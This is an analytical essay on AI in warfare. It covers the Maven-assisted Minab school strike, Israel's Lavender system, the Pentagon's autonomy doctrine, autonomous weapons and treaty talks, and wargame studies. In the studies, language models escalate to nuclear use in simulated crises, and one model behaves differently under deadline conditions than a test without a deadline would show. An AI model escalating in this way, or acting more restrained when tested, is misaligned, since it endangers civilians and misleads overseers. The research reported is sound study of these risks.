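The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a Washington Institute analysis by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that American forces had struck more than 13,000 within 38 days. Jessica Dorsey, who studies AI and the law of war at Utrecht University, told Banker that American strikes hit about as many targets in the first four days as the coalition against Islamic State had hit in its first six months. That is roughly 45 times as fast. AI explains only part of the difference, because Iran has many fixed bases that planners could list in advance, while Islamic State's fighters moved among civilians.

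This pace limits how long teams can review each target. If 20 teams worked around the clock to check 1,000 targets in a day, each would have 50 targets and 28.8 minutes for each one. The figure of 20 is illustrative, since the Pentagon has not said how many teams it used. Planners also choose many first-day targets before a war begins, and if the same teams worked around the clock for five days, they would have 2.4 hours per target. Reviewing every target for an hour within a single day would take 125 teams working eight-hour shifts.

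Faster software does not reduce this requirement unless it also speeds up checking. If it only speeds up nomination, the list of targets grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind each target.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, while a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children.

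The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the two. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school had a website and was active on social media. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, so a stray missile does not explain the deaths.

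The United States was almost certainly responsible for the school strike in Iran, but Washington had not formally accepted responsibility by late November. Several news organisations have cited US officials who confirmed it. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and had not released the findings by 26 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, citing CNN, that the military also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike.

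Most public information about AI's part comes from officials who described the unpublished inquiry to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity. By their account, the main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. Staff entered the old listing into Maven with other possible targets, and the site was among the recommendations for the first day. Some people at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information.

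Nobody outside the inquiry can check this account yet, and even if it is accurate, it does not show that AI chose the school on its own. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses this point, and former military officials told Semafor in March that people, not AI, were to blame. The public evidence does not establish whether Claude ranked the site or drafted a justification for attacking it, or whether anyone looked at a recent image before approving the strike.

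Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. This difference may have been decisive at Minab. If the officials are right, some staff trusted Maven to catch errors that Palantir did not think it was meant to catch.

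Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that the company does not know what role Claude played, if any, in the strike on a school in Iran. In an interview described by Manson and Chang in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, Amodei said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies and that "a human makes the final decision". He believed this principle had been obeyed and said the strike showed why it matters. The strike shows the principle's limits at least as clearly, because human approval based on an outdated file does not protect the people in the building.

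The Pentagon says the Minab strike is still under investigation. It has also said, about its AI in general, that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its systems do not autonomously select or strike targets. That may well be true of this strike, but we would still not know how closely anyone examined the recommendation.

A targeting process with several reviewers looks safer than it is when they all use the same file. Suppose four people check each target in turn, and each fails to catch a wrong target 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all four would miss a wrong target once in 625 cases. If all four rely on the same outdated entry, the last three checks add almost no protection. The same kind of correlated error can make ten trading firms sell at once, and here it can occur within a single chain of command.

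The best protection is a reviewer who uses different information. Civilian-harm specialists had often provided such a review in recent years, though it was not mandatory. After a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, the Biden administration built up teams of these specialists. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the teams by about 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Working eight hours a day for ten days, that person would have had less than five minutes for each of 1,000 targets. None of the specialists reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts, but mapping nearby civilians was part of the specialists' job and the school was easy to find.

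UN investigators considered the failure to verify the target worse than negligence. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking while aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, American forces relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, an old label in a database was not the only reason for the strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already called the attack unlawful in March. The White House dismissed the UN report, which is not legally binding, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

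### Lavender and the Israeli reply

The disputed record at Minab described a building, but in Gaza Israel has also used software to score individual people. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender as a database that combines phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. These clues are indirect, because a family fleeing bombing may change address as often as a militant does. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets.

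The most serious claims come from six intelligence officers interviewed by two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, which published their accounts in April 2024. The officers said that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. They said the army approved its use after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. One described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

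The officers also said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. If they are right, somebody judged proportionality once, in advance, for a whole class of attacks. Economists would call that automation whether or not a computer applied the rule. The law requires a comparison of the expected harm with the advantage for each attack, and that advantage may vary greatly from one junior militant to another.

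The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and that the military assesses expected civilian harm for each strike. Israel also says that a person must approve every lethal action, and has likened its targeting software to a glorified Excel sheet.

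Both sides could be right about the software, since a database can contain scores and an officer can approve each strike in 20 seconds. They disagree about how carefully officers checked the targets. Wood and colleagues note that public information about Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli analysts. Six consistent accounts are substantial evidence about practice in some units, but they cannot show how common that practice was. The army could settle much of the dispute by releasing records of how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected.

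### Better information or more targets

One argument for using AI in targeting is that people make mistakes without it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members, expecting an attack, reported that it was descending. Software that challenged the mistaken report might have saved the passengers. Slower decisions are not always safer. Before the 2021 Kabul strike, analysts watched an aid worker for hours and still mistook him for a terrorist.

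AI also helps forces protect their own people. Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Warning a pilot carries far less risk to civilians than nominating a building as a target, because a false alarm usually leads only to a detour.

Software could have helped at Minab too. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancy to a person. An LLM could search for a school's website at each of 1,000 sets of coordinates much faster than a team of analysts could. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg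 that it has already caught some anomalies. It would also be easy to have an LLM write the strongest argument against each strike alongside the legal justification, so that the lawyer sees both sides.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice can produce them faster. Better image recognition would not solve this problem. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets on the Ukrainian front because they are camouflaged, but works better in a large offensive against unconcealed targets. The school in Minab was not camouflaged. The error was in the file, so even a perfect building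 detector would not have caught it.

Even if AI makes each target nomination more accurate, the total number of mistakes can rise. Suppose a staff without AI proposes 200 targets, of which 2% are wrong, and a staff with AI proposes 1,000, of which 1% are wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrong targets rises from four to ten. The additional mistakes could still be justified if the extra strikes ended a war sooner, and commanders often argue that speed does this. The Iran war is poor evidence for their argument. The head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November.

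Commanders decide whether the time AI saves goes into checking targets or finding more of them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told a Stanford workshop that ambitious officers may use that time to make more decisions rather than better ones. Limiting how many new targets each reviewer handles per day would prevent this but slow targeting somewhat. The delay would matter most for strikes on mobile launchers and least for strikes on long-standing buildings.

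### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon is preparing to choose targets faster. In April 2026 it approved a revised targeting doctrine but did not announce it. The document is unclassified but unpublished. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV republished its report. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

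The doctrine also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and notes that AI-assisted decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. The drafters also expect AI to improve the data itself by comparing information from several sources. A similar check could have caught the error at Minab. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision took several years and expanded the guidance on civilian harm.

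The chapter describes a direction and does not authorise any particular system. Much depends on which actions the AI would initiate. Letting it redirect a satellite to photograph a suspicious site again would often improve the evidence. An AI that could launch missiles would raise the separate problem of weapons that attack without human approval.

Human monitoring also changes what happens when reviewers run out of time. Suppose the 20 teams in the example can each examine 30 targets properly in a day, or 600 in all, and the system proposes 1,000. If strikes need approval, the other 400 have to wait, unless an officer approves them unexamined. Under monitoring, all 400 go ahead unless someone stops them. A command that adopted monitoring could keep some of the protection of required approval by letting AI start only information-gathering steps and requiring approval for any step that uses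 force.

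## Weapons that select and attack targets themselves

An officer who approves strikes from a list at least has the chance to look at each target, but nobody gets that chance with an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets itself once a person has activated it. Any weapon that works this way counts as autonomous, whatever it looks like. Anews, a Turkish news channel, points out that many military drones don't count because a pilot makes the decisions, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. Sea mines that explode when they sense a ship's magnetic field, which navies laid by the thousands in the Second World War, arguably qualify.

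### From activation to attack

Before launching a drone that hunts tanks, for example, the crew loads a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that will count as a tank, such as a certain shape and heat. They also set a search area, a time limit and a threshold for how closely an object must match the profile. After launch, the drone flies back and forth while its software compares everything the camera picks up with the profile. When an object passes the threshold, the drone checks that it is still inside the permitted area, follows the object and dives at it.

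People made every judgement in that sequence before take-off. When they chose the threshold, they decided how many tractors they would risk hitting for each tank, without having seen any of the tractors. They may not know which vehicle the drone will hit, or when or where. A crew knows roughly what it has authorised if it allows the drone ten minutes over one square kilometre of desert, because it can inspect the whole area first, but not if it allows six hours over a farming district.

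### Ship guns, loitering munitions and lost links

Ship defences are the least controversial of these weapons. The Phalanx gun usually fires over open water, has a range of only a couple of kilometres, and has a sailor present who can switch it off.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. Most models send pictures to an operator, who picks the target. The Israeli Harpy finds and attacks radars without an operator choosing them. It rarely attacks the wrong type of target, since few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. But it cannot detect whether the radar is in a field or beside a hospital, so whoever launches it has to know what is nearby.

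Jamming has pushed Ukraine and Russia further towards autonomous weapons. A small attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the signal often fails as the drone drops towards its target. Many drones in the war now carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The pilot locks on to a vehicle and the software steers the drone into it, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. Under the Pentagon's definitions such a drone is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. The attack can still go wrong if the software loses the vehicle behind a tree and picks up another, or if soldiers beside the vehicle surrender during those 18 seconds.

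In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers at several air bases. Ukraine's security service said drones that lost their signal switched to AI and continued along a planned route. The same month, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searched for and selected targets with an onboard computer. If this description from Russia's enemy is accurate, the V2U is a fully autonomous weapon. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a link to an operator. They did not establish whether the drones had attacked in this way or killed anyone.

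According to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter digest of press coverage, NPR reported in November 2026 that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. That is consistent with pilots choosing most targets and software guiding the final approach. It is hard to be more certain because a wrecked drone rarely shows whether a person or software chose its target.

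### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented failures involved a defensive system with a crew in charge. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, killed three allied airmen. On 23 March 2003 a battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew thought it was under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. A British inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including classification rules that were too broad, a probable fault in the Tornado's identification signal and a battery operating without its full communications equipment.

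On 2 April another battery shot down an American Hornet and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). The Patriot's radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer told the crew to bring the launchers to ready, which was not an order to fire. But the crew had left the system in automatic mode, and it fired.

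In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that crews had been trained to trust the software, and that there were so many flights that even very rare errors were likely to kill someone. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the system had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the missiles on the crews' screens would then have been friendly aircraft, even though the software classified 99.99% of sorties correctly.

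### Speed, jamming and soldiers' lives

Supporters' first argument for autonomy is speed, and for missile defence they are plainly right. A missile flying five metres above the waves appears on a warship's radar about 28 kilometres away. It reaches the ship in about 90 seconds if it flies just below the speed of sound, and in about 30 seconds at three times that speed. The Patriot shootings show the danger of acting so quickly, but they are a stronger argument for better identification and narrower settings than for switching the automation off.

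The same argument is much weaker for attacks on fixed targets. Armies most want the freedom to automate attacks on mobile launchers and swarms of incoming drones.

Jamming is a better reason for automating attacks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Those figures come largely from people who build or use the drones, but even a smaller gain would be large. The gain mostly supports letting software finish an attack on a target that a pilot has already chosen. Both armies also avoid jamming by using drones connected to their pilots by a thin optical fibre, whose signal jammers cannot block. The fibre runs out after some tens of kilometres and snags on trees, so the case for letting software choose the target is strongest on long flights, where no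 link survives.

Drones also keep soldiers out of danger. They cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine and reduce the risk to aircrews, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Remote control already gives most of this protection. Autonomy adds to it by letting one crew launch many drones, which matters because both sides now hunt drone pilots.

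### Could a machine obey the law better than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the most ambitious argument for these weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that soldiers break the law of war because they are frightened, angry or exhausted, and robots are not subject to these states. Because a robot has no life to protect, it can wait for better evidence where a soldier would shoot first. In Arkin's view, robots would only have to behave better than soldiers do. He pointed to a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians and fewer than half agreed that all civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

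Arkin also sketched a design in which an "ethical governor" would sit between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. The governor would refuse every attack by default and allow one only if the orders required an attack on that kind of target, no rule forbade it and the expected civilian harm was acceptable.

It is fair to compare these weapons with real soldiers, and critics who compare them with an ideal soldier do not answer that argument. The governor's weak point is its inputs. It has to distinguish a fighter from a farmer carrying a long object, and somebody has to give it a number for acceptable harm, which the law of war leaves to a commander's judgement. Better emotional control would not have helped at Minab, where the error was in the file. Modern AI models are far better than those of 2010 at interpreting images, so the identification problem may shrink, but no army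 has published a test showing that a weapon can tell fighters from civilians in a town.

Whether a robot waits for better evidence also depends on the threshold its army sets. An army that cares about civilians can set it high and accept losing some drones, but one that has just cut its civilian-harm staff by 90% might not. Arkin himself favoured a moratorium until such weapons could match human conduct.

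### Unpredictability, dignity and cheap mass killing

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target, the area and length of the search, and use where civilians are present.

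Those limits make sense because a weapon's mistakes depend on what it encounters. Say a drone recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 2% of tractors for tanks. Over a desert with five tanks and five tractors, it would on average identify 4.75 tanks and mistake 0.1 tractors for tanks. Over a farming district with five tanks and 500 tractors, it would identify the same 4.75 tanks but mistake ten tractors for tanks. The same drone would have passed a test in the desert. Enemies and other machines make a weapon's effects even harder to predict. Two autonomous forces facing each other could escalate within seconds, much as trading programs did in the flash crash, but with no exchange to pause them.

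Official American evidence on reliability is limited but not reassuring. KJZZ reports that six of ten officials building military AI who were surveyed by the Government Accountability Office had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

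The objection from dignity is that it is wrong for software to decide that a person should die, because nobody has considered that person's life. It would apply even if the machine made no mistakes. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told Al Jazeera that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm raises a "fundamental ethical concern". Defenders reply that shelling also kills people whom nobody has considered individually, and that a man killed after a 20-second check by an Israeli officer got little more consideration than he would have got from a machine. This shows that some human decisions involve little respect, but not that respect is worthless, and a gunner who shells a trench has at least decided to attack the people in it. The objection does not apply to machines that shoot down missiles, which is why the ICRC's ban would cover weapons aimed at people but not the Phalanx.

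People outside the armed forces worry most that autonomous weapons would make mass killing cheap. A militia with 20 pilots who each fly 15 attack drones a day can launch 300 a day. If the drones find their own victims, the militia can launch as many as it can buy, and at an assumed $500 each, 10,000 cost $5 million. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already easily buy or build autonomous weapons. Nobody has publicly documented a massacre by such drones. But drones already do great harm, though most still have human pilots. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones. The need for trained pilots is one of the few remaining limits on such attacks, and autonomy would remove it.

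### Why rivals automate anyway

A government can accept all these objections and still build the weapons. Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or automate. Each cell gives country A's payoff, then country B's.

| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. A does better by automating either way, and so does B, so both automate and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. The balance of power stays the same, but both sides now have the accidents and less time to think. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine uses the same reasoning where it cites rivals' progress in AI.

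A promise to hold back doesn't change the outcome of this game, because each side does better by breaking it. Verification can change the outcome by making cheating less attractive. Let d be the chance that B discovers A's cheating early enough to automate too, before A gains from it. By cheating, A gets 2 if caught and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 2d. This is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint when d is greater than one half.

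Even then, holding back is safe only if the rival is likely to do the same. A country that holds back against a cheater expects 1 + d, which is still less than 2. Holding back is the better choice when the chance that the rival is also holding back exceeds (1 − d) / d. With a 60% chance of detection, a country would need to be 67% sure that its rival is holding back, and with an 80% chance, only 25% sure. Better inspection therefore lets countries cooperate with less trust.

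The value of d is probably low for autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count missile silos by satellite, but a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that does not only in a software setting, which its owner can change the day after an inspection. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed in 2013 that states keep a sealed record of every attack, including the video and the operator's command, and publish a digital fingerprint of it. Investigators could later ask for the record of a suspicious strike and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This could show that a person ordered a particular attack, but it would not reveal a fleet of autonomous weapons that an army was holding in reserve for a war.

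The payoffs are invented, and they leave out the harm done by weapons that fail. If failures such as friendly fire lowered the expected payoff from automating by more than 1, holding back would be better whatever the rival did, and no treaty would be necessary. No one concluded from the Patriot shootings that the harm was that great.

Past weapons treaties offer evidence for both sides. Richard Lennane, an ICRC adviser quoted in Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, argues that treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines changed how countries fight. In 1995 states banned blinding lasers before armies had fielded them, but few generals badly wanted them, so states had little to gain by cheating. Landmines are the closer parallel. Most countries joined the 1997 ban, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and over the winter of 2025–26 Finland, Poland, Estonia,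 Latvia and Lithuania left it because they feared Russia.

### The American directive and the command

American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve most new ones before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt from this review as long as they don't target people. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that the January 2023 revision left the core of the directive unchanged. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't judge how strict the review is.

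On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the 2023 text by 3 September. The Pentagon had not published one by the end of September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays The Washington Post, and the 2023 text was still the latest public version in early December. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the defence secretary must by law notify the defence committees within 30 days of any modification and explain the reasons. Congress should therefore hear of a change even if it is not published.

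The order also requires a review of the directive every year, which is sensible for such a fast-moving technology but makes the limits easier to loosen. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should treat the software linking sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring tools like Maven under the rules for weapons. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, objected to the 90-day deadline because of the risk of friendly fire. The senator wrote that allies might withdraw bases or overflight rights after an accident, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing one.

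The Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer is to lead. Vincent reports that the Pentagon intends to send its choice of commander to the president by 7 January 2027. Sources disagree on whether Congress must approve the command. Vincent writes that it needs a statute. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm the commander and special buying powers may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports weak support in Congress. Meanwhile, the Army's October guidance calls for faster fielding of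 autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires" (artillery and missiles) by the 2028 fiscal year.

### Anthropic's refusal

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its contract, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that endanger national security, and Anthropic sued. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's actions in February and March as unprecedented coercion of a leading American technology firm.

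Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who should decide how the military uses AI, but their views on autonomous weapons were closer than the dispute suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement.

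The government has a strong case. Voters elect the president, not Anthropic's chief executive, and no army can rely on a system that its supplier might switch off during a battle. To prevent this, the White House's June order requires that no company be able to disable or degrade military AI without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, though it allows waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

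But "any lawful use" restrains little where no law applies. No American statute forbids autonomous weapons, and the main limit is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite alone. A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a law, since another supplier may agree, but the buyer does learn from it that the people who know the model best do not trust it with the job. Congress could settle the matter by putting the directive's core requirements into a statute.

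### Two more years in Geneva

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. After more than a decade of discussion, government experts agreed in September 2026 on the elements of a possible agreement. According to Washington Post reporting relayed in Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours in closed session on the last day and removed requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, that states take account of ethics, and that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) still found some merit in the result, which affirms that the law requires human control and judgement.

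The convention's members met again from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. The Swiss chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding one. Le Poidevin reports that it argues the existing law of war provides a framework and prefers something closer to guidelines. Russia also opposes binding rules, and its procedural objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans looked for a compromise. The newspaper also listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement, though NPR had counted France and Germany among the states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

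The meeting ended on 21 November. Members gave the experts until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, after some countries refused the word "negotiate". The experts will then recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

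Most governments wanted more. Anews reports that in October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, and that the ICRC urged governments to act on it. These states do not all want the same thing, since an instrument need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 states in Geneva that supported a treaty. The coalition wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition had asked for a one-year mandate, warning of unlawful killings and of a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a death.

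Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving the talks to the UN General Assembly, where a single country cannot block a treaty. The treaty would not bind states that stayed out, probably including the United States and Russia, so it would not change their strategic incentives toward each other. It could still forbid its members to make, buy or sell drones that select and attack people on their own, which would do more to keep those drones from militias and criminals than another two years of drafting.

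## AI advice in crises and nuclear decisions

If two automated forces began shooting at each other, their governments would have to decide how to respond. AI is more likely to influence that decision through advice than to make it, since hardly anyone proposes leaving it to a machine, least of all when nuclear weapons are involved. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, imagine a staff officer at the American headquarters in Europe who gives an LLM data on Russian troop movements and asks how to deter an attack. The answer may reach a president as one of three options on a page, with no indication of its source.

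The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how such a decision differs from choosing a target. Targeting staff can learn from thousands of earlier strikes, but President Kennedy had almost no precedents. Unlike a building on a target list, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, kept adjusting to what he expected Kennedy to do. Kennedy's aims changed too. Many of his advisers first wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites, but he chose a naval blockade, and he ended the crisis partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. Feedback came decades too late, as Americans did not learn until 1992 that Soviet troops in Cuba had nuclear weapons during the crisis for use against an invasion.

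### Language models in simulated crises

No two states have ever fought a nuclear war, so researchers study nuclear decisions through wargames, simulated conflicts in which players decide what each side does. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes wargames with LLMs as the players. Eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another LLM described the consequences.

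All five models in the study escalated, even in scenarios that began without an attack, and the level of conflict sometimes jumped by more than half in one turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear strike. Nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2% of actions by the two other models with safety training, and about 7% of actions by a version of GPT-4 without that training. These models are long obsolete, but the study set the pattern for later studies.

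Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Making the model's output less random cut the average escalation score by 48%, and an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation first cut it by 57%. They concluded that calls to restrict LLMs in national security were premature. But if such a short instruction can halve the score, a careless or hawkish one could presumably raise it. The score also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand could have scored very well.

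*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared LLMs with 214 national security experts in a war game. The experts formed 48 teams and advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to favour holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon handle targeting.

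Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. Advisers are useful to a president partly because they disagree, so an LLM that imitates a whole team is a poor substitute for real advisers.

The most detailed simulation is by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a random accident replaced a model's choice with a harsher one, and only that model knew about the accident.

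At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks happened only three times, twice because an accident worsened an already extreme choice. When faced with nuclear threats and strikes, opponents reduced their level of force only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

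GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most with the circumstances. In open-ended games it usually held back and lost to both other models. In games with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Real crises often have deadlines, and a safety test without one could have made GPT-5.2 look much more restrained than it was.

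### Where the escalation comes from

Payne's rules may explain part of this result. The side that escalated more in a turn gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. Both players could see earlier results, so they could learn that escalating gained territory. But the rules can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without either side going beyond nuclear threats.

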